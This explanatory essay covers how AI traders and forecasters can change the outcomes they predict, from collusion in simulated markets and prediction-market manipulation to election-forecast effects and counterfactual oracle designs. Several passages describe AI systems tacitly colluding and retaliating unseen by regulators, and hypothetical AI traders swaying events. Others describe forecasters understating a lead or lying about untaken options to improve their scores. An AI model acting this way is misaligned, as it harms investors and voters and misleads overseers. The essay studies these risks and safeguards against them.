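### Learning to hold back

Two traders who know the same thing would earn more if they both traded less. In the running example, they earn $444 each when they compete. If they agreed to buy 500 shares each, the price would rise only to $101 and they would earn $500 each, but either could then earn more by breaking the agreement and buying more shares.

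| Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | 667 | $444 | $444 |
| 500 | 500 | $500 | $500 |
| 750 | 500 | $562.50 | $375 |

Human cartels deter cheating by threatening to punish it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs could do the same without communicating. They put two Q-learning traders into an extended version of Kyle's market. Each trader received the asset's current value, stored only the previous price and value, and learned from its own profits. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, continuing each session until neither trader had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took about 20 million to 50 billion periods, far longer than most real markets would stay the same.

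The traders' average profits were between the competitive and cartel levels however much noise trading there was, but the reasons depended on the amount of noise. With little noise, a trader could detect cheating from the price. If the price moved too far, both traders switched to aggressive trading for a while, which reduced their profits and made cheating unattractive.

When there was a lot of noise, prices carried too little information for this to work, and the traders held back because of an error in learning. Noise affects the profit from a large order more than the profit from a small one. If a large order happened to lose badly, the program gave it a low value and stopped trying it, so the mistake was never corrected. If a large order happened to do well, the program kept using it until its estimate fell to a realistic level. The errors that remained therefore made large orders look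 worse than they were. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the earlier one "artificial intelligence".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the Wharton paper itself denies any agreement or intent. The objection is strongest for the second mechanism, where neither trader is responding to the other. Other investors are still worse off in both cases, and the price becomes a worse forecast of the asset's value because the informed traders' trades reveal less of what they know.

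Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether traders punish cheating. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions, with the same random numbers in both. Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but the rival did not react at all, and cheating was profitable. A program that optimized only immediate profit, which later punishment could not deter, held back even more. When Tran and Yu cut the noise to a tenth of its original level, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

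This is less of a contradiction than it may seem. Dou and colleagues had proved that punishment can sustain collusion only if the market also has enough investors who respond to the price without trying to infer anything about the asset from it. The market Tran and Yu describe has no such investors, only informed traders, noise traders and a market maker.

Koulouris and Campajola found much clearer punishment between execution algorithms. They trained ten pairs of sellers, and both sellers in every pair had lower costs than they would have had by competing. When the researchers forced one seller to make a large first sale, the other sold faster over the next few periods, driving down the price while the first still had units to sell. The first seller lost more from this than it had gained from the large sale. The simulation had almost no random price movements, so each seller could infer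 the other's trades from the price, which would be much harder in a real market.

Researchers still disagree about what such results mean. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes work that attributes high profits, and even apparent punishment, to how the programs explore and learn. Koulouris and Campajola checked that their sellers had tried trading both more and less than the competitive amount during training, so a simple failure to explore is a less likely explanation for their results.

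Large language models have not shown much of this behaviour so far. In Tran and Yu's trading market, GPT-5.5 placed orders of almost exactly the competitive size. In a separate pricing game, only one of nine models given instructions but no special training punished a rival for cutting its price. A small model that they trained against a price-cutting rival learned to match its cuts. Two copies of this model then kept prices high, and in four of nine training runs they retaliated enough to deter cheating. Copies trained against a different rival earned the same profits but never retaliated, so a regulator who looked only at prices and profits could not tell the two pairs apart.

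Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. They describe their study as a proof of concept, and neither that study nor the two follow-ups examined trading by real firms.

### The record of AI forecasters

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that had hundreds of entrants and ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was less than 150 hours. The London company Mantic came second, ahead of every human entrant, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

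The entrants were not necessarily the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be chance, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places, so the safest reading is that the best AI systems are now about as good as expert teams on questions that resolve within a few months.

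Their profits are harder to assess. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is almost 16 doublings, and someone who repeatedly bet everything on a fair coin would win 16 times in a row about once in 65,000 attempts. One such success among many small accounts could therefore be luck, but Preseen also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, which makes skill a more likely explanation.

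Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder said he couldn't do it again, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his system had already taken it. This is plausible because large bets move the odds. Multiplying $1.9 million by the same factor would require more than $100 billion from other traders, and once the system's bets move the odds to its own forecast, it has nothing more to gain by betting further. A $35 account avoids this problem because its bets are too small to move the odds.

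Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, which came fifth in the cup, had gained 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio that started at $100,000. FutureSearch also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says customers already use its forecasts for trading decisions and that this is "probably already having a small impact". One of Mantic's investors says hedge funds are particularly eager for its forecasts. Metaculus scored the tournament forecasts against outcomes, but the claims about market-beating returns and customers come from people with a financial interest in the companies.

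### Traders who can decide the outcome

Kyle's trader can affect the price but not what the asset is worth. Some people who bet on event markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket may be able to influence the event itself. The position that gives them this influence often also gives them the best information about the event.

In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) model a prediction market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who bet on a vote in which they are the only voters. Each votes 0 or 1, and the market pays according to the average, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The price starts at 0.5. Alice can move it first, then Bob, and each earns the amount by which their trade reduces the price's squared error.

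Suppose Alice raises the price to 0.9 and plans to vote 1. If Bob also votes 1, the average will be 1, and he can earn only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 by moving the price to 1. If he votes 0, the average will be 0.5, and he earns (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 by moving the price to 0.5. Bob therefore earns more by voting 0, whatever he thinks, and Alice loses 0.16.

Alice can avoid this by stopping at 0.75. Bob then earns 0.0625 either way, and under the model's assumptions he votes 1 and moves the price to 1. Alice earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, three times as much as Bob. They split the available profit without communicating, and the final price matches the outcome exactly, because they chose the outcome to fit their bets.

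Prices stay informative if Bob is unlikely to trade. In the model, he votes honestly whenever he stays out of the market, so Alice has to predict his vote and her price reflects what she expects. But even a small chance that he will trade changes her behaviour. If she thinks he has a 75% chance of favouring 1, she stops at 0.75 unless he is more than about 95% likely to stay out.

The model leaves out markets on outcomes that each person can influence only slightly, such as large elections. It applies better to markets on a committee vote or a product's release date, which a few insiders decide. Companies that use markets to choose between policies face a related problem, because traders' bets influence which policy the company adopts.

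People can also try to change a news report used to settle a bet. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, wrote that people betting on Polymarket had threatened him over his report that an Iranian missile had struck open ground in Israel. Interceptions did not count as strikes under the market's rules, so people who had bet against a strike would gain if he reported that the missile had been intercepted. Fabian refused to change his report.

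An AI trader would have the same incentive if it could contact sources, post news or pay people, and if its developers rewarded it for profit. The reports about Kalshi's successful bots contain no accusations that they tried to influence events. The risk comes from combining accurate forecasts, money to bet with and the ability to act on the internet, each of which is becoming common. Developers could reduce this risk by letting a system trade without giving it any other way to influence events, and by keeping it out of markets where its own trades might affect the result.

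### When many systems react alike

Price impact adds up across traders, so systems that each have a small effect can have a large one together. Suppose bad news lowers a share's price by $1, and every $1 fall leads automated funds to sell another 500 shares. With the λ of the earlier example, those sales lower the price by another 50 cents, which leads to 250 more sales, and so on until the total fall is $2. In general, if the funds sell s shares for each $1 fall, they multiply the first fall by

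1/(1 − λs).

Suppose a stock's price falls $1 for every 1,000 shares sold. If funds respond to each $1 fall by selling 900 shares in total, an initial $1 fall grows to $10. If they sell 1,000 or more, the selling continues until they run out of shares or other investors step in. Funds with different models would sell at different times, and some would buy. If they all use the same model, their combined sales can be large even when each fund is small.

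In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading more correlated and worsen market stress. Dou and colleagues say shared models could also make collusion easier. The simulated traders in their study all used identical algorithms.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee went further in April 2025, warning that trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it. This would be a form of steering, and the example of the copied forecast suggests how it could be profitable. A system that had bet on falling prices could sell heavily to start a fall, then profit as other funds' automatic sales pushed prices down further.

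In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. High-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse, according to research that Aldridge cites. Their programs ran on rules that people had written, so the crash is not evidence that a system learned to cause stress for profit, and the Bank's warning about that remains a hypothesis. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked much of the data they would need. Without records of which firms rely on the same models, authorities would struggle to tell whether a sudden sell-off came from shared software or from many people reacting separately to the same news.

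## Election forecasts and voters

A trader who acts on a bad forecast loses money, but a voter usually loses nothing, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. People may therefore change their vote or stay home because of a forecast they have not checked carefully. If enough of them react the same way, the forecast can change who wins.

### How a forecast can reach the result

Some people like to vote for a winner, so a forecast may draw them to the candidate who is ahead, which is called the bandwagon effect. Others may rally to the candidate who is behind, out of sympathy or to prevent a landslide, which is called the underdog effect. Many people never change sides but won't bother to vote if the race seems settled. When the favourite's supporters do this, commentators usually call it complacency.

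Forecasts also reach people who can affect an election in other ways. Donors and volunteers may give up on a candidate who seems sure to lose, journalists may stop covering her, and her party may move its staff to closer races. Officials can react too. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) mentions James Comey, the FBI director who told Congress shortly before the 2016 election that he was reopening an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later said he had felt it was his duty to tell Congress because he was certain she would win.

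A forecast tends to be self-fulfilling when it leads voters to back the expected winner or donors to give up on the expected loser. It tends to be self-defeating when voters sympathize with the expected loser or the expected winner's supporters become complacent. These effects can offset each other, so a forecast could affect many people and still leave the result unchanged.

Experiments have found bandwagon effects more often than sympathy for underdogs. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average when participants saw polls. *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior* (Dahlgaard et al.) also found a bandwagon effect, with no sign that it varied between social groups. But participants in an experiment may know little besides the poll results, while real voters have often chosen a party years earlier.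 The Conversation's *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect* (2024) found only limited evidence for bandwagon effects.

The strongest evidence from real elections concerns rankings based on earlier votes. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Pons and Tricaud of 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections. Coming first rather than a very close second helped candidates in later voting. Part of this advantage came from a bandwagon effect and part from strategy, such as voters uniting behind the stronger of two similar candidates. A forecast could help voters coordinate in the same way, though an actual ranking is more convincing than a prediction.

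In six British experiments with more than 14,000 people, Barnfield, a political scientist at the University of Essex, found that voters expected a party to do better if its support had just risen to a given level than if it had stayed at that level. This was true even when the rise was within the margin of error. Someone who wants a party to look strong could therefore compare its latest poll with an older one in which it did badly. The experiments measured what people expected to happen, not how they voted.

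### A lead that disappears

Suppose 52 of 100 voters favour candidate A and 48 favour candidate B, and 60% of each group would normally vote. Complacency lowers turnout among A's supporters by two percentage points for every ten points by which A's published chance of winning exceeds 50%. B's supporters don't react to the forecast.

| Published chance that A wins | Turnout among A's supporters | Votes for A | Votes for B |
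|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 31.2 | 28.8 |
| 60% | 58% | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| 73% | 55.4% | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 90% | 52% | 27.0 | 28.8 |

Candidate A wins after any forecast below about 73% and loses after any forecast above it. If these numbers were exact, no forecast could be correct, because the reaction function would drop from 100% to 0% at that point.

Real elections are less certain, which smooths out the jump. Suppose the polls put A on 52% of the vote with a standard error of two points. If errors are normally distributed, A has an 84% chance of winning if nobody sees a forecast. If a newspaper publishes that figure, turnout among A's supporters falls to about 53% and A's chance falls to about 31%. Because A's chance now varies continuously with the published forecast, the 1954 theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists. Here it is about 65%.

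The result in this example depends heavily on who reacts to the forecast. If just two of B's supporters had switched to A, the likely winner, after the 90% forecast, A would have won by 28.1 votes to 27.6. If discouragement had reduced turnout among B's supporters as much as complacency reduced it among A's, A would have stayed ahead whatever the forecast, because a fall in turnout changes the winner only if it is larger on one side.

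### Do win probabilities keep people at home?

Westwood and colleagues tested whether people react differently to a candidate's chance of winning than to her expected share of the vote. In their first study, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Some saw a projected vote share between 45% and 55%, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, between 13% and 87%, and some saw both. People who saw the chance of winning were 7% more certain who would win. Those who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide. Of the people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number when estimating her share of the vote.

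In the second study, 1,171 people each started with $15 and played five rounds of a game on one of two teams. They won $2 if their team won the round and lost $2 if it lost, and they could pay $1 to vote for it. Before they decided, the researchers showed them a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. Showing a chance of winning that was 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and showing one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect.

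The reaction in the invented example is slightly stronger than the game's estimate. With that estimate, A would lose after a forecast above 77% instead of 73%. But the game's results don't support the example's assumption that only A's supporters react. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that a high chance of winning discouraged people more than a low one did, and if both sides stay at home equally, the favourite still wins.

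Their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Clinton in 2016 therefore holds only if Democrats reacted more than Republicans. They point out that the websites publishing these forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences, and that more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected Clinton to win comfortably. Forecasts gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. About 2% more votes for her in those three states would have made her president. Forecasts could therefore have made her lose the election, but nobody has measured their effect on her vote.

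People were arguing about the paper before the journal published it. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, reports an objection from the forecaster Nate Silver, who said the experiment showed that people were underconfident rather than overconfident. Gelman could not find this in the paper, but Silver's objection has some merit, because people who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put it at only 70% on average. They underestimated her chance of winning and overestimated her margin, so the effect on turnout depends on which belief matters more when people decide whether to vote.

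Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, agreed that people misread probabilities but doubted that this affects turnout. Four of their studies, with 854 people in total, found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. One reply in the discussion was that saying you will vote takes no effort. In the first study by Westwood and colleagues, 93% of people said they would vote, which left little room for a forecast to change anything. In the game, people had to give something up to vote.

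Urminsky also argued that the misreading is small in close races, where turnout matters most, and large only in races that a few missing voters could not change. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a small lead can produce a high probability. In Gelman's example, as in the invented race, a candidate with 52% support has an 84% chance of winning. Gelman agreed that probability forecasts confuse people, but concluded that he didn't know whether they can swing an election.

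Field experiments disagree as well. Before elections in 2010, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters polls with either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. By contrast, *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* reports an experiment in seven states in which telephone messages about contests decided by few votes raised turnout more than an ordinary reminder did.

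The largest effect was among voters who knew something close to the actual result. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when they used to vote after the mainland's exit polls had come out. An ordinary poll leaves much more doubt, which may explain why it has less effect. If voters came to trust an AI forecaster almost as much as an exit poll, its confident forecasts might keep far more people at home than today's forecasts do.

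### Moving the odds on purpose

If betting odds affect donors and voters, a candidate's supporters have a reason to bet on her even at a bad price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that politicians have often placed such bets. Economists had mostly expected other traders to quickly reverse the effect of such bets on the odds, since anyone who spots a wrong price can profit from correcting it.

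Rasooly and Rozzi tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, a site with its own currency that users could turn into donations to charity. They randomly chose to raise each price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone. No bet cost more than about $2. The gap between the raised and lowered prices began at 10 points and was still 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. One explanation is that some traders inferred from the changed prices that somebody had relevant information.

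Busier markets were harder to manipulate. In markets with an above-median number of traders, a third of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Prices also seemed to recover faster if the forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, because traders could consult that instead. A follow-up in 110 markets whose currency could be converted into dollars gave similar results, and the bets cost less than $16 on average.

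These markets were all far smaller than a presidential one. Moving a large market costs much more, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect the effect might last longer there, because correcting the price would also be expensive and a huge bet looks well informed.

According to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling*, an unknown trader accounted for a third of the bets on Mitt Romney on the prediction market Intrade during the 2012 presidential race and lost nearly $4 million. *Why we trust real polls over prediction markets*, by Morris and Nir, points out that a French trader moved Donald Trump's price on Polymarket in 2024 with more than $30 million in bets. Those bets paid off when Trump won.

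Neither case proves manipulation, because someone who thinks a candidate is underpriced and someone who wants her to look strong may make the same bets. The way they trade can help tell them apart, since a trader who wants profit hides her orders, like the informed trader in Kyle's model, whereas a manipulator wants the price to move. A $4 million loss could be cheap advertising for a presidential campaign that spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

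News organisations now give these prices a much larger audience. Undark reports that since December 2025, prediction markets have partnered with CNN, CNBC, Yahoo Finance and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*. *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) reports that television networks added market odds to their midterm coverage, although 60% of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos opposed betting on elections.

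Market prices can also feed into other forecasts. Decision Desk HQ, an election forecaster, combines them with polls and past results, according to WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026). Someone who manipulated the prices could therefore also shift the forecast, and readers might think two independent sources agreed.

Forecasts can also move markets. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues think the faulty forecast caused both increases, since little else was happening at the time.

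### The 2026 midterms

Americans bet more than ever on the elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won the House and the Senate. Kalshi's trading on election markets exceeded $2.5 billion, up from $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). The money was spread very unevenly. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) reports that Florida's race for governor attracted $44 million on Kalshi but only $141,000 on Polymarket, and that one congressional race in the state drew less than $32,000. The odds in a market that small would be much easier to move.

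Both companies said that about 98% of their favourites had won. A high rate is easy to reach because most American elections are not close. If 400 of the 435 House seats were safe, someone who got all of those right and tossed a coin for the rest would be right about 96% of the time. The markets also made some clear mistakes, such as giving the Republican Darline Graham a 70% chance in the South Carolina Senate race, which she lost. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis, which found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near the end, when the polls were out of date.

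Some of the odds shown on television probably reflected AI forecasts, since people already use AI forecasters to trade on Kalshi (see the previous section). There seems to be no public estimate of how much of the election trading was based on AI forecasts.

Morris and Nir report that Heartland Forward and the Public Sentiment Institute added AI-generated "respondents" to their survey samples of real people. A language model can answer a survey as if it were, say, a retired teacher in Ohio, and its answers may be plausible because it has learned how such people tend to think. Morris and Nir see some promise in using these answers for prediction, but object that generating more of them can't create new information about public opinion.

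When a survey includes voters invented by a model, the number of respondents can be very misleading. A thousand real people, chosen at random, give a margin of error of about three points, and a larger sample reduces it. But if the model makes its invented voters six points too favourable to one party, inventing ten times as many won't reduce that error. If a third of the sample is artificial, the whole survey is off by two points, which is enough in the hypothetical race to turn an 84% chance of winning into an even one. Voters and donors may then react to a forecast based partly on opinions that nobody holds.

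The only published attempt to measure the odds' influence before these elections seems to be an experiment supported by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, reports that odds changed which candidates people considered electable. Dagens PS's *Studie* gives the figures. Nearly 2,000 people who said they were registered to vote judged invented candidates for Congress. They picked a candidate as the likely winner 10 percentage points more often if her Kalshi odds were 67% rather than 50%, and 20 points more often if they were 84%. Only 19% thought prediction markets were accurate, and warning participants about the markets made no difference.

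It is reasonable to expect a candidate with better odds to win, so this result does not show that the odds misled anyone. It also does not show that the odds changed any votes. No study seems to have measured how forecasts or odds affected turnout, vote choice or donations in these elections.

Comparing forecasts with results can't fill this gap. In August, Angie Nixon won Florida's Democratic Senate primary by more than ten points, although Kalshi had given her about a 5% chance and her opponent had outspent her 16 to 1. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis of 645 primaries by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, in which underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than their odds implied. The group argues that such odds affect which candidates seem electable. If low odds did drive away donors and voters, the effect was too weak to make the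 odds accurate, but the underdogs might have won even more often if the odds had not been published.

Odds can also do harm after the vote. Prediction markets had favoured Spencer Pratt, a Republican, to reach the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. When he lost in the June primary, right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud. Dagens PS reports that some of their posts on X carried paid-partnership labels. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reports that experts feared more such claims in November.

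### A forecaster that can foresee turnout

A forecaster who understood complacency could avoid the newspaper's mistake in the invented race by publishing 65% instead of 84%. This forecast would be correct, but it would still reduce A's chance of winning by 19 points compared with publishing nothing. She could lower her expected Brier loss from 0.229 to 0.216 by announcing 60% instead, because A would then have a 72% chance and the result would be easier to predict. Training an AI system to minimise this loss on live elections would reward it for understating A's lead.

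A supporter of B would prefer to publish 84%, because doing so would more than halve A's chance. She could defend the figure as exactly what the polls implied, and an auditor who looked only for false claims about the polls would find nothing wrong. A chatbot that gave different voters different figures in private would be even harder to catch. AI systems can already change people's political opinions by arguing openly, and a forecast may meet less resistance because it doesn't look like an argument.

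Suppose instead that all the campaigns rely on one AI system, which gives candidate A a 95% chance of winning a district. A's party moves its money elsewhere because the seat looks safe, and B's party does the same because it looks hopeless. A then wins, and the forecast looks right. If the system had underestimated B's chances, nobody would find out, because neither party spent money on the race. The same error could affect hundreds of districts. When campaigns use different forecasters, one of them is more likely to contest a seat that the others have given up.

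A private forecast avoids public reactions, but it gives the buyer an advantage. If only A's campaign knows that A has an 84% chance of winning, it can tell its supporters that the race is tied and keep their turnout up. If only B's campaign knows, it can leak the forecast. Either campaign could order many forecasts and release the most useful one, and voters couldn't know about the rest.

### Blackouts and vote shares

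France bans the publication of election polls from the day before the vote until voting ends, and Italy bans new polls for the last 15 days before the vote. The evidence from the French overseas territories strongly supports withholding exit polls while people can still vote. It supports a two-week ban on ordinary polls less strongly, because these polls affect turnout much less and help voters who want to back the stronger of two similar candidates.

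A blackout also doesn't cover private forecasts, so it increases the advantage of campaigns that can pay for them. Betting sites abroad can keep publishing odds, and a voter can ask a chatbot who is going to win. A government could extend the ban to chatbots' answers, but that would restrict what people may ask in a private conversation, which seems hard to justify for an effect that nobody has measured.

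Publishing vote shares instead of win probabilities would be easier. Gelman and Julia Azari recommended this after the 2016 election, and Westwood and colleagues' findings support it if the aim is to keep turnout up. But vote shares lead people to underestimate the favorite's chances. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote put her chance of winning at about 60%, when it was 87%. People shown both figures were less likely to confuse them, but still expected a bigger victory than people shown only the vote share. Prediction markets can't easily switch to vote shares, because most of their election contracts pay out on who wins.

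News organisations could also refuse to show odds from markets with few traders. Averaging prices over a week would reduce the effect of a sudden bet, but the effects Rasooly and Rozzi found lasted much longer than a week.

A large news site could test these choices by randomly assigning readers to see either a win probability or a vote share, then comparing the two groups' turnout using public records. In the United States, these records show who voted but not for whom. If turnout is around 60%, the site would need about 9,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference. Readers would also see forecasts elsewhere, so the test would probably understate the effect of a forecast that everyone saw.

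## Counterfactual, conditional and competing forecasts

The election forecaster's employer could remove her incentive to understate A's lead by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads, asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond, or making her compete with another forecaster.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that answers each question as if nobody would ever read the answer. A user asks about something a program can check later, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle answers, and a random device decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people read it, and the oracle gets no reward whatever happens next. Occasionally the device hides it. An automated program then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring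 rule. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it did not.

A hidden answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by giving the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the answer. It gets no reward for starting a bank run or persuading readers to give it more freedom, because an answer can do these things only when someone reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* illustrates this with a diagram containing two copies of the world, where the answer affects one copy and the reward depends only on the other.

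Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the oracle's forecast. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted to it, and the result was

actual profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast.

A small neural network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. For example, if a company would make 6 with no published forecast, the network forecasts 6, but publishing that forecast leads the company to make 7.8.

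A forecaster who wanted the published forecast to be correct would solve p = 4.2 + 0.6p and announce 10.5. Repeatedly retraining on published results would raise the forecast from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5, converging on 10.5. The oracle's forecast of 6 is too low for an investor who wants to know what the company will make, but it correctly estimates what the company would make if nobody read the forecast, and so without the excitement that the forecast creates.

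The design is well suited to warnings. In the earlier epidemic example, no published forecast could be correct, because the government closed schools only if the forecast was above 50%. A counterfactual oracle would answer 90%, the risk if nobody warns the government. That answer would still be correct after the government closed schools and reduced the risk to 10%.

### What hidden answers cost

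The oracle learns slowly because only hidden answers are scored. If the device hides 1% of answers, the oracle has to answer 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored ones. People also have to do without the hidden answers, so they would get no warning of about one epidemic in a hundred.

The questions must have answers that a program can check. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle learns nothing useful unless the hospital tries the treatment whenever the device hides the answer.

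When the device hides an answer, users must not ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle would learn to predict what happens after people read the second one's answer, instead of what happens when nobody reads any answer. This condition is harder to meet now than in 2017, because anyone can ask several chatbots the same question. Competing companies could agree to hide their answers to a question at the same time, but they would have little commercial reason to.

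Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the oracle maximize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise, it could publish an answer today that makes it easier to get tomorrow's hidden answer right. Developers could create this incentive by accident if they ran several versions for a year and kept the one that scored best on hidden answers, because each version's published answers would have influenced the outcomes used to score its hidden ones.

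*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only inside the system's own model of the world. The system finds the answer that would be most accurate if users saw a blank screen, then shows them that answer. Users always get an answer, but the training data no longer include cases where they saw a blank screen, so the system has to infer how they would behave. The paper suggests inferring this from occasions when users asked about something else, since those answers gave them no information about the present question.

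Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers. This makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message, but its answers can still be self-fulfilling because people read every one it gives. For example, a one-word answer such as "insolvent" could start a bank run.

### One forecast for each response

A *conditional forecast* gives a separate probability for each action that people might take. In the epidemic example, the forecaster announces a 90% risk if the government does nothing and a 10% risk if it closes schools and bans large gatherings. The government takes these measures and the 10% forecast is correct, but the 90% forecast would have been correct if it had done nothing. Boeken and colleagues solve a simpler version of this example, in which the outcome of each action is certain. They also point to climate scientists,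 who forecast temperatures separately for different levels of pollution.

The method works here because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the government's decision. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome *forecast-invariant*, given the action, if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) means that someone publishes the forecast F. Once we know which action the government took, knowing which forecast it read tells us nothing more about the outcome.

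Their main theorem on conditional forecasts relies only on a diagram of causes and effects, not on how strong the effects are. Every system that fits the diagram has a correct conditional forecast if and only if the outcome is forecast-invariant in every such system. The outcome is forecast-invariant in all of them exactly when the action blocks every path in the diagram between the forecast and the outcome.

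A path can stay open in two ways. First, the forecast may affect the epidemic directly, because people who read that the risk is 90% may stay at home whatever the government does. Second, the government may have private reports from hospitals. If it closes schools despite a reassuring forecast, those reports were probably alarming, and the epidemic is probably worse than the closure alone would suggest. The forecast then gives us information about the outcome even though we know the action. A correct forecast may still exist in such cases, but the diagram isn't enough to guarantee it.

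Conditional forecasts are less useful to members of a crowd than to a government or a doctor, who control the action they are asking about. A forecaster could announce that the bank with three large depositors has a 2% chance of failure if fewer than two of them withdraw and a 98% chance if at least two do. Both figures are correct whatever the depositors do after reading them. But each depositor mainly wants to know whether the others will withdraw, and the forecast doesn't include that.

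### Lying about the option nobody takes

People can take only one of the actions, so forecasts for the others are never tested, like the false forecast of a jam on Route A in the earlier traffic example. Suppose a hospital will use whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast success rate. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. Boeken and colleagues use these figures to show how a forecaster can gain by lying about A.

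| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment used | Patients who recover | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The lie halves the number of recoveries, but it improves the forecaster's score because B's results are easier to predict. An auditor who checked the forecasts for B would find them accurate.

Changing the scoring rule does not solve this problem if the hospital always uses the treatment with the better forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score can then guarantee that the forecaster scores best by being honest about the better treatment and letting the hospital choose it. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to decide which ones are good. Boeken and colleagues proved that under some other decision rules, the forecaster can gain even by lying about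 the action people do take. For example, a rule might select the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to the truth.

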